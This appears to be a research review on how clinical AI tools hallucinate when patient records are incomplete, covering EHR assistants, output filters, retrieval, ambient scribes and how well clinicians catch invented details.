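A comparison with doctors avoids some of these problems. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) found more invented statements in a model's summaries of hospital stays than in physicians' summaries (*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*). Incomplete records can't fully explain that difference, although the physicians may have known things about their patients that weren't in the record.

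### Fixed automations and open chat

Besides the chat, ChatEHR runs seven automations, each applying a fixed prompt to fixed types of data. One looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and another for infections after surgery.

An automation should be less prone to gap filling than an open chat, because its developers know in advance which facts the task requires. They can make sure the software loads the right data and test it on cases with known answers. In the chat, users can ask about anything and may select records from the wrong period.

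Stanford's published figures can't confirm this, however, because they measure different things. Shah and colleagues report unsupported claims per summary for the chat, but for two of the automations they report how often clinicians gave positive feedback on flagged patients. The rate was 81% for hospice care and 77.9% for a service in which other doctors help surgeons look after their patients. The infection screen has a target of only 10%, because it deliberately flags many patients so that it misses few. Some automations have no such figure.

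The 19% of negative feedback on hospice care is not a hallucination rate. A clinician may agree that a patient is suitable even though the model invented a symptom in its explanation, or disagree even though every fact in the explanation is correct. The feedback also doesn't cover patients the automation failed to flag. Applying the chat's claim checker to the automations' written explanations would make the results for the chat and the automations more comparable.

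Models can also do poorly on fixed tasks. In Stanford's first two pilots, about two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight shift summaries for nurses was. These rates don't measure hallucinations either, since a summary can be free of them and still leave out what a nurse needs.

User ratings are too sparse to show whether low hallucination rates understate the risk in practice. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, and Scout's users rated 4.2% of its answers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) reports that feedback declined at a European hospital when its assistant moved from a pilot with 28 physicians to routine use by 1,028 people. Satisfied users may also have missed invented facts.

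### How much of this is gap filling?

Most errors in these studies seem to misstate information in the record rather than fill gaps in it. ChatEHR averaged 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 (31%) corresponded to nothing in the record. The others contradicted or distorted something that was there. Reviewers who read the errors from the July pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person and misunderstood care plans, such as tests for a lung problem described as tests for a heart problem.

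Gao and colleagues checked five Scout outputs by hand and found some related content in the patient's chart for all 187 claims. If the claims were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wholly invented claims would be 1.6%. But the physicians who designed the tasks had picked charts they already knew, so those charts may have had little missing information.

*Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* also reports apparent timing errors. Fifteen surgeons rated summaries written from real records, and 26 of the 35 lowest ratings for correctness involved the number of days since the operation. According to the paper, raters "initially interpreted" these as errors, which suggests that some of the summaries may have been right.

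Other studies attribute most errors to poor reasoning. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) analysed 178 failures in 148 patients. Of these, 25 (14%) were factual errors, a category that included hallucinations. The other 153 were failures to apply knowledge to the patient's situation, such as acting too soon or following an unsuitable protocol. The study also cites Kim and colleagues, who had physicians mark the errors in models' answers about published cases and attributed 64–72% of medical hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge.

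These findings are good evidence that gap filling isn't the main cause of errors in hospital assistants, but weaker evidence that it is rare when a required fact is missing.

One problem is that "gaps in knowledge" here means things the model never learned. A model can fill in a fact missing from its input through faulty reasoning. In the tests with incomplete risk scores, most wrong answers came from assuming a value for a missing item, which a reviewer could reasonably class as a reasoning failure. The largest category in the NHS study, premature action caused by overconfidence (51 failures), may include cases in which the model acted without a fact it needed.

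Kim and colleagues asked models to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses using case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Published case records normally contain the facts a reader needs to follow the diagnosis, so the models probably had few gaps to fill. All three tasks also depend heavily on reasoning. We would therefore expect mostly reasoning errors here, regardless of how models handle incomplete records.

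ChatEHR's published rate of unsupported claims has a similar limitation. Shah and colleagues classed 42.3% of queries as questions and 30.6% as requests for a summary, but they checked only the summaries. Gaps in the record probably do the least harm in summaries, which require few specific facts and let the model leave out anything it doesn't find. A question such as "Has this patient ever had a reaction to penicillin?" requires one particular fact, so a missing entry matters much more.

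Stanford's two categories also don't cleanly separate gap filling from other errors. The checker compared each summary with the full patient record, but the model had only the data the user had selected. For example, a user might select only the past year, and the model might write "no previous operations" although the full record lists one from 2015. The checker would count this as an inaccuracy because it contradicts the record, but the model was filling a gap, since it didn't have the older entry. Some of the 1.60 inaccuracies per summary could be of this kind. Some of the 0.73 hallucinations per summary are probably true claims whose source the checker missed.

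The emergency department study, by contrast, offers some evidence that gaps in the record lead to errors. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan section of the summary, which is also where major hallucinations were most common in GPT-4's consultation notes. In both cases, the reason may be that doctors don't spell out the whole plan and the model adds what usually comes next. But the plan is also hard to summarise correctly when the record is complete, so the pattern doesn't prove that gaps caused the errors.

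ChatEHR's low share of invented claims could even result from its instruction not to fill gaps. Stanford could test this with questions that users have already asked. Clinicians would identify the questions that the loaded data can't answer, and researchers would then run each one with and without the instruction. The share of definite answers would estimate h1, the hallucination rate when there is a gap, for real questions about real patients. The share of the original questions that were unanswerable would estimate g, the share of cases with a gap.

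## Systems built so that the model need not fill gaps

Stanford told ChatEHR's model not to fill gaps, but an instruction can't guarantee that it won't. Some designs go further by supplying every fact the model may use and blocking output that goes beyond those facts, by looking up missing facts, or by refusing to write until somebody provides them. If such a design works, the model in practice receives input as complete as in a test, so a low hallucination rate from the test should carry over.

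### A filter that traces every number

Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, describes MedROAD V3, which warns staff when a heart patient in intensive care may be getting worse. Every five minutes, statistical models estimate the risk that the patient will need a ventilator or drugs to support the circulation, or will die, within 12 hours. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the software produces a written alert:

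1. It puts the risk score, the threshold and the five features that contributed most to the score into a fixed prompt.
2. A Claude model writes three sentences that give the risk, the two main reasons for it and a recommended action.
3. One check confirms the form of the alert, such as the number of sentences.
4. A second check extracts every number in the alert and looks for a match among the supplied values, allowing for rounding.
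5. If an alert fails the first check, or fewer than 90% of its numbers match, the software replaces it with a fixed template.

These alerts are short and usually contain only a few numbers, so a single invented number is normally enough to put an alert below the 90% cutoff and get it rejected. An alert with ten numbers would still pass with one invented.

The filter can catch an invented dose or laboratory value. It compares numbers and not words, so it misses most other errors.

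| Error | Example | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | A dose that was not in the prompt | Yes |
| Misread value | Two supplied numbers swapped | No |
| Wrong direction | A falling blood marker described as rising | No |
| Wrong inference | Unsafe advice based on correctly quoted values | No |
| Invented fact without a number | "No known drug allergies" | No |
| Omission | The most important reason left out | No |

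Some of these errors came from MedROAD's own software. It labelled every change in a blood marker as "rising", so it could report a falling level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, to Claude as rising. The fixed template also named a blood pressure trend as a main reason for a high risk score when that trend had lowered the score, and both checks missed the error.

Boulanger tested the filter on 180 alerts generated from the records of past patients. No clinician reviewed the alerts, and nobody used them in a patient's care. The two checks rejected seven alerts, all wrongly. Four contained the word "white", which the first check treated as a description of the patient's race although it came from "white blood cell count". The other three mentioned the 12-hour forecast period, and 12 was not on the list of supplied numbers.

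The number check therefore found no invented values in the 176 alerts that reached it. If the check would have caught any invented number, the 95% upper bound on the share of alerts containing one is 1.7%. That is a good result for the model, but it doesn't show that the check works, because a check that could never detect an invented number would also have found none. Boulanger therefore reports no detection rate.

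*DIASENTINEL* (2026) reports that the rule-based checks in its diabetes screening system caught all 12 planted errors and raised no false alarms on 12 clean reports. With only 12 errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. A language model correctly judged whether guideline text supported a claim in 36 of 40 cases. All the test cases were synthetic.

### Gaps filled before the model sees them

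MedROAD's statistical models need a value for each of 86 features, but many patients lack some of the tests. If a laboratory result is missing, the software uses an earlier one, scaled down according to its age. If there is no recent result, it enters the midpoint of a fixed range. The midpoint for sodium is a normal 140 mmol/L (from a range of 100 to 180), but for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, it is 10 mg/dL (from a range of 0 to 20), which would indicate severe kidney failure.

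When the software fills in a missing value, a separate feature records that it was missing, so the statistical models can learn to discount the filled-in value. But a check for empty fields would find none, and if the filled-in value entered the prompt, the number filter would accept it as supplied.

In 22% of the 180 cases, the absence of a lactate test contributed most to the risk score. The software still listed this absence with the other four contributions under the heading "Top physiological drivers". One alert cited both a reduced lactate value and "a pattern of missing lactate measurements". Boulanger has since changed the labels but has not repeated the evaluation.

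Medication data had a similar problem. The research database extract contained no prescriptions, so the software used an empty medication list for every patient in training, which looks the same as the list of a patient who takes no drugs.

### Looking up the missing facts

Another approach is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. It works well for general facts when the search finds the right text. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested models on questions about a German surgical guideline. Retrieval reduced hallucinations about the content from 42% to 4%, as scored by an automated judge.

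In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), a system answered 70 questions about UK guidelines, retrieving ten passages for each. These passages always contained the necessary information, and the system's best model scored 0.995 out of 1 for faithfulness to them. This was in effect another test of h0, the hallucination rate when the input has no gaps.

Retrieval can be much less complete. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts assess a standard retrieval system on 200 questions. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and the 16 passages retrieved for each question covered 33% of the statements that a good answer needed. Answers with retrieval were slightly less factual than answers without it. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewording the searches helped. The models tested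 were GPT-4o and a small Llama model, both now old.

Stronger models don't necessarily benefit more from retrieval. *MAM-AI* (2026), on an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, found that retrieval hurt larger models more than small ones, perhaps because the larger ones could already answer correctly without it. Models can also answer wrongly when given the right text. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guideline 96.2% of the time when it received the exact excerpt it needed.

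Checking the answers afterwards can remove many of the remaining errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, 32 answers (1.7%) still contained a genuine error after the system checked and corrected its drafts.

### When the retrieved text does not suffice

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what models do when retrieval doesn't provide enough information. They call a text sufficient for a question if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. The answer need not be true, so a record that wrongly lists a penicillin allergy is sufficient for a question about allergies.

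Models abstained less often when they received retrieved text.

| Model | Abstained without text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decrease is desirable, because the text answered many of the questions. But models also became more willing to answer when the text was insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that the small model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. The questions with insufficient text may also have been harder, which could explain part of the increase.

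Models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, partly because they had learned the answers in training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against abstaining whenever the text is insufficient. When they combined a sufficiency check with the model's confidence, the share of its answers that were correct rose by 2–10%. Using confidence this way is sensible for general facts, but a model's confidence about a patient's allergy can reflect little more than how common allergies are.

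These models are now old, and the questions weren't medical. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) provide a biomedical follow-up in *CLADE*, though with small open models. They asked the models which disease a drug treats or should not be used for, and supplied text that named only the broader disease family. For example, the text might say that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) when the answer was an inherited form of it.

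Models abstained 13.8 percentage points less often when the text named only the disease's family than when it mentioned neither the disease nor its family, and about half of the additional answers were wrong. The researchers also edited the same passages, either replacing the disease with its family or deleting the sentence that named the disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower with the replacement than with the deletion, so the partial information itself caused the effect. Telling the models to abstain when the text named only a broad category did not solve the problem.

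Adding a relevant fact to undecidable risk-score cases had a similar effect. If a record says only that a patient "reacted to an antibiotic", a model might write "penicillin allergy".

*ClinTraceBench* (2026) tested more directly how models handle missing patient facts, with 1,500 questions about things the patient's record never stated. The right answer was always that the information was insufficient. The table shows how often models answered anyway.

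| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 64.5% | 11.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% | 10.5% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 0.6% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 79.6% | 7.4% | 25.3% |

With the full record, h1 (the hallucination rate when there is a gap) was therefore between 9% and 30%. All four models did better with only the last visit, presumably because there was less related material to mislead them. But loading only the last visit would remove facts that other questions need, so it would lower h1 but create more gaps.

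Software can also keep searching until it has enough text to answer, as does the Google system that Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*. This may help if a penicillin reaction is mentioned only in an old letter, but repeated searches will not find an allergy that nobody recorded.

### Billing codes and insurer rules from databases

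Awan and Raza propose that the model write the clinical argument in insurance letters and that ordinary software fill the administrative gaps from databases. Hospital and practice software already stores billing codes, scheduling systems record where a treatment will take place, and insurers publish many of their requirements. A US rule from 2024 requires some insurers to make prior authorization available electronically in a standard format.

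The researchers have not built or tested this system, but the reasoning is good. If software inserted the billing codes, the model would not need to supply them from its training knowledge.

The software must still select the right entry. In Aiumtrakul and colleagues' kidney letters, most of the wrong codes were real codes for the wrong stage of disease, so a check that only confirmed each code exists would have accepted them. A rule that calculates the stage from the kidney function value would have caught them.

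Rayeed and colleagues measured how much this selection step matters. When they gave their software the correct disease family, a medical database listed the right disease 98.5% of the time. The software found the right disease only 26.8% of the time when it had to identify the family from the text and then choose a disease from the list.

A database of insurer rules won't include rules that insurers don't publish or that they apply at their own discretion, and it can't supply missing facts about a patient. A rule may require a patient to have tried two cheaper drugs, but the information on whether this patient did has to come from the record, the patient or another doctor. The software can still use the rule to determine which patient facts to look for.

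### Required fields and questions to the clinician

A completeness check compares the record with a list of required facts before the model writes. Duke's prior authorization tool does this, and its authorization status was correct in all 83 past cases. To judge how well it detects gaps, however, we need to know how many of those cases it should have stopped. If there were 20, catching all of them would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 14%.

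Such a check works only if missing information is left blank. MedROAD's midpoint values would pass it, and so would an allergy field that changes a blank to "none". Each required field must distinguish "confirmed absent" from "not known". Similarly, one of the prompts for consultation notes allowed "unknown" as an answer.

The check also covers only the items on its list. A risk score has a short, fixed list, and an insurer's criteria can provide one for a letter, but a consultation note has no such list.

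Once the software has found a gap, it can ask the clinician. Claude Opus 5.5 did this well in Vera Zúñiga's simulated emergency cases, but it answered too early more often when the simulated clinician couldn't always help. So a system that asks questions also needs a rule for what to do when nobody knows the answer.

Longer tasks are harder. In the simulated hospital system of Chen and colleagues, where most prior authorization requests lacked a document or evidence, GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, at 29.3% of attempts, and completed only 16% of the tasks in all three attempts. Its failures had many causes, so the success rate doesn't measure how often it overlooked a gap. But a hospital could hardly rely on an agent that fails this often to find every missing document.

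### When a low rate carries over

A rate measured with complete input applies to one of these systems if the system detects incomplete cases and stops them. No detector is perfect, so its miss rate has to be part of the calculation. Let m be the share of incomplete cases that the detector lets through, and suppose that it never stops a complete case. As before, g is the share of cases with a gap. The hallucination rate among the documents the system produces is then

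rate = ((1 − g)·h0 + g·m·h1) / ((1 − g) + g·m)

If m is 0, this equals h0, so the low rate still holds. If m is 1, the detector has no effect and we get the original formula.

Joren and colleagues published enough results to calculate m for two detectors. They tested several detectors on 115 pairs of questions and texts, and the best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified 93% correctly. Its precision and recall imply that 53 of the texts were insufficient and that it accepted 4 of them, a miss rate of 7.5%. A smaller model, FLAMe, accepted 10 of the 53, or 19%. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that the check runs on every question and must cost little to run, so developers may prefer a small model.

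The table uses these miss rates, with h0 at 1% and h1 at 50%. The two values of g come from the survey of primary care visits and from the published case reports.

| Detector | Miss rate | Rate if 13.6% of cases have a gap | Rate if 48% have a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.7% | 24.5% |
| FLAMe | 19% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Perfect | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

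Even an imperfect detector removes most of the additional hallucinations. How good it has to be depends on how common gaps are. Undetected gaps cause no more hallucinations than complete cases do if

m ≤ (1 − g)·h0 / (g·h1)

With the same figures, the detector may miss up to 12.7% of incomplete cases if 13.6% of all cases are incomplete, but only 2.2% if 48% are.

The table may understate the risk because it uses the same h1 for gaps the detector misses and gaps it catches. A record with a lot of relevant but incomplete information could mislead both the detector and the model that writes the text, particularly if they are the same model. The miss rates also come from a small set of general questions, and Gemini's rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 18%. A hospital would have to measure m on its own records, for example by deleting required facts from complete cases and counting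 how many of those cases the detector fails to flag.

Gemini also raised false alarms, classing 4 of the 62 sufficient texts as insufficient. At that rate, a practice that sends 43 insurance letters a week would have two or three needless stops, in addition to about six justified ones if 13.6% of its cases had a gap.

The low rate also covers only the cases the system releases. If a clinician supplies the missing fact, a stopped case becomes complete. If the clinician dismisses the warning and tells the system to write anyway, the case is still incomplete and should count towards m.

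## Whether clinicians catch invented details

An invented allergy in a draft note harms nobody if the doctor deletes it before signing. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered an AI scribe safe for patients as long as someone reviewed each note before submitting it. Whether review is enough depends on how many hallucinations the reviewers catch.

As before, g is the share of cases with a gap, and h0 and h1 are the hallucination rates without and with one. Let c0 be the share of hallucinations that reviewers catch when the input was complete, and c1 the share they catch when there was a gap. Then

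rate after review = (1 − g)·h0·(1 − c0) + g·h1·(1 − c1)

If clinicians catch the same share of hallucinations whether the input is complete or incomplete, review lowers the risk, but a test with complete input still understates it by the same factor as it would without review. If they catch a smaller share of the hallucinations that fill gaps in the input, the test understates the risk by more.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

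Many patients can write to their doctor through an online portal, and some hospitals have a model draft the reply. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check these drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit every draft before sending it.

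On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. If that is the range across the four drafts, then in a third to a half of the misses, the doctor edited the reply but left the error in.

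With only four errors, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. They were inaccuracies and potentially harmful omissions, and these categories don't separate details invented to fill gaps from contradictions. Doctors may also read more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them first. If doctors discard most drafts, fewer faulty ones will reach patients, but a doctor who edits a draft may still miss the error in it.

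Making doctors form their own opinion first may not be enough to protect against AI errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians and an AI system for interpreting heart sounds that became less and less reliable. Even when the physicians had to commit to an initial classification, their diagnoses got worse along with the system's. This evidence is indirect, because diagnosing from heart sounds is a different task from checking a draft.

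### Errors that doctors find in scribe notes

A doctor checking an AI scribe's note has at least attended the consultation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts, typically about four hours after the visit. They reported hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). In nine drafts (2.5%), they thought the hallucination carried a risk of serious harm if uncorrected.

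The errors that physicians at Davis reported included a history of osteoporosis without supporting evidence and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not planned. Doctors can therefore catch invented details, but the 11.5% includes only the hallucinations they noticed. In Asgari and colleagues' study, probably 25–35% of GPT-4's consultation notes contained a hallucination. If the true rate at Davis was similar, the physicians noticed hallucinations in a third to a half of the affected notes. The comparison is rough because the products and definitions differed.

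The physicians knew they were assessing those drafts and may have looked less closely in routine use. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, of which 143 (14.9%) had no edits. If hallucinations were as common in unedited notes as in the rated drafts, about 1.7% of all notes, or 130 of the 7,545, entered the record unedited with a hallucination that a physician would have noticed when asked to look. The true number may be lower, because physicians are more likely to leave a correct note unedited. However, the estimate leaves out any hallucinations that remained in edited notes.

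*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 238 physicians were assigned to use one of two scribes or to work as usual. Physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 visits over two months. In surveys, they said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. The inaccuracies were most often omissions, according to HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits*. The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild.

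That is reassuring about immediate harm, but doctors can report only the inaccuracies they notice. A false record of "no known drug allergies" may also do no harm until somebody prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to, perhaps years later.

Studies of edits also don't show which errors clinicians missed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes. Of the edits, 40% involved tests, procedures and orders, and 27% involved medication. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). Clinicians also deleted symptoms that nothing in the consultation supported. But every note in the sample had been edited, and the researchers did not look for remaining errors.

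Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians for a second study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. One complained that the AI scribe "says something I don't even know where it took it from". Others had found a spouse's transplant listed as the patient's, or details in the note from a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy. These clinicians recognised the errors because they remembered the consultation.

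### Is a filled gap harder to catch than a contradiction?

If a draft says "no known drug allergies" and the record lists a penicillin allergy, a doctor who opens the allergy list will see the conflict. If the record has no allergy entry, the doctor has to notice that the statement has no source, then remember whether the patient has any drug allergies or ask them.

This is a good reason to expect filled gaps to be harder to catch, and research on omissions indirectly supports that expectation. *For the record*, a review of scribes and similar tools, notes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also states that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations. The false statement in a filled gap is visible, but the reviewer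 still has to recognise that its source is absent.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared how often clinicians catch details invented to fill gaps with how often they catch contradictions. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a trial in a paediatric emergency department. A model drafted discharge documents for 58 children, and clinicians edited 48 of the drafts. They removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%).

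An unsupported addition resembles a filled gap, while a wrong expansion distorts something that was in the notes. The result is therefore evidence against the argument above, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance if the errors were independent. However, clinicians may have deleted some additions as unnecessary without realising they were unsupported. A wrong expansion can also look correct because it matches the letters of the abbreviation, as when a doctor writes "MS" for mitral stenosis, a heart valve problem, and the model expands it to "multiple sclerosis".

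Whether clinicians catch an error may depend more on how plausible it looks than on whether it fills a gap in the input. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often makes mistakes that don't fit the sentence, such as "cost" for "cough", so a reader can spot them without a source. An invented "no known drug allergies" is harder to spot this way because it fits almost any note.

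Whether doctors catch invented details also depends on what they remember. A doctor should easily recognise the invented physical examinations that Fox and colleagues found in notes of remote consultations, but may not remember whether anyone asked about allergies. Someone who asks a hospital's AI assistant to summarise ten years of records has no memory of most of them.

The table shows how much it matters whether clinicians catch invented details. It uses the same assumptions as before: 13.6% of cases have a gap, h0 is 1%, and h1 is 50%.

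| Caught with complete input (c0) | Caught with a gap (c1) | Left after review, complete-input test | Left after review, in practice | Test too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 7.7% | 8 |
| 33% | 33% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 8 |
| 82% | 33% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 26 |
| 27% | 82% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2.5 |

The second row uses the catch rate from Biro and colleagues' simulation for both kinds of case. The third row is hypothetical and assumes that filled gaps are much harder to catch. The last row treats the emergency department's two rates as if they measured c0 and c1.

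Researchers could test this directly by giving doctors the same draft, with the same false allergy line, and varying only whether the allergy field in the patient's record is filled in or blank. They should also include correct drafts, to measure how often doctors change correct statements.

In the emergency department trial, reviewers rated no discrepancy as seriously consequential in any of the 117 final records, whether or not the record started as a model's draft. For the 58 that did, the 95% upper bound on the share with such a discrepancy is 5%. Most errors that clinicians miss probably do little harm, but a trial of this size can't rule out rare serious ones.

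### After an error enters the record

A missed hallucination can also mislead whoever reads the record next, including another model. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by adding synthetic AI-generated content to hospital records that predate language models. Tentative diagnoses without support in the record passed into later summaries, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect them. A clinician checked 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automated evaluator on 22 about whether such diagnoses had spread. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in current hospital records, which contain a different mix of human and AI text.

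Once a false allergy is in the record, a doctor who checks a later summary against the record will find the allergy listed there. The first reviewer, who can still ask the patient, has the best chance of stopping the error.

### An assistant that comments on the clinician's work

A tool that sometimes hallucinates can still reduce the total number of errors. The best-known evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, treat most of its patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to review what the clinician has entered and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it.

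*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't, across nearly 40,000 visits. Penda had split the clinicians within each clinic in a way equivalent to random assignment. A panel of 108 physicians rated the documentation of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
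|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 21.9–40.5% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 1.0–18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9–24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8–18.3% |

That means one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits. The comparison should include any documented errors that the tool's hallucinations caused, so it measures the net effect, which a hallucination rate can't.

The study has several weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded it and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). They judged the documentation, so a clinician who wrote better notes could appear to give better care. Penda coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their peers. In the first month, before this coaching began, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment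 errors were small and not statistically significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at the same network. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. Experts rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better with the tool.

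Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. They judged the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those responses must have been to safe and appropriate advice, so the clinicians' main problem was probably not fully following it. Clinicians can therefore discount good output from a model as well as accept bad output.

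AI Consult comments on the clinician's work but does not write the record, so a false comment has no effect unless the clinician acts on it. A false statement in a scribe's draft, by contrast, enters the record if the doctor overlooks it. For example, when AI Consult reported no signs of dehydration in a patient whose note didn't record hydration status, a clinician who ignored the comment would have left the record unchanged.

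Penda also set AI Consult to show a red alert when vital signs were missing, so that the clinician would measure them. The Penda results are good evidence that a model can improve care despite its errors, but they don't show how many invented facts doctors miss when the model writes the note.
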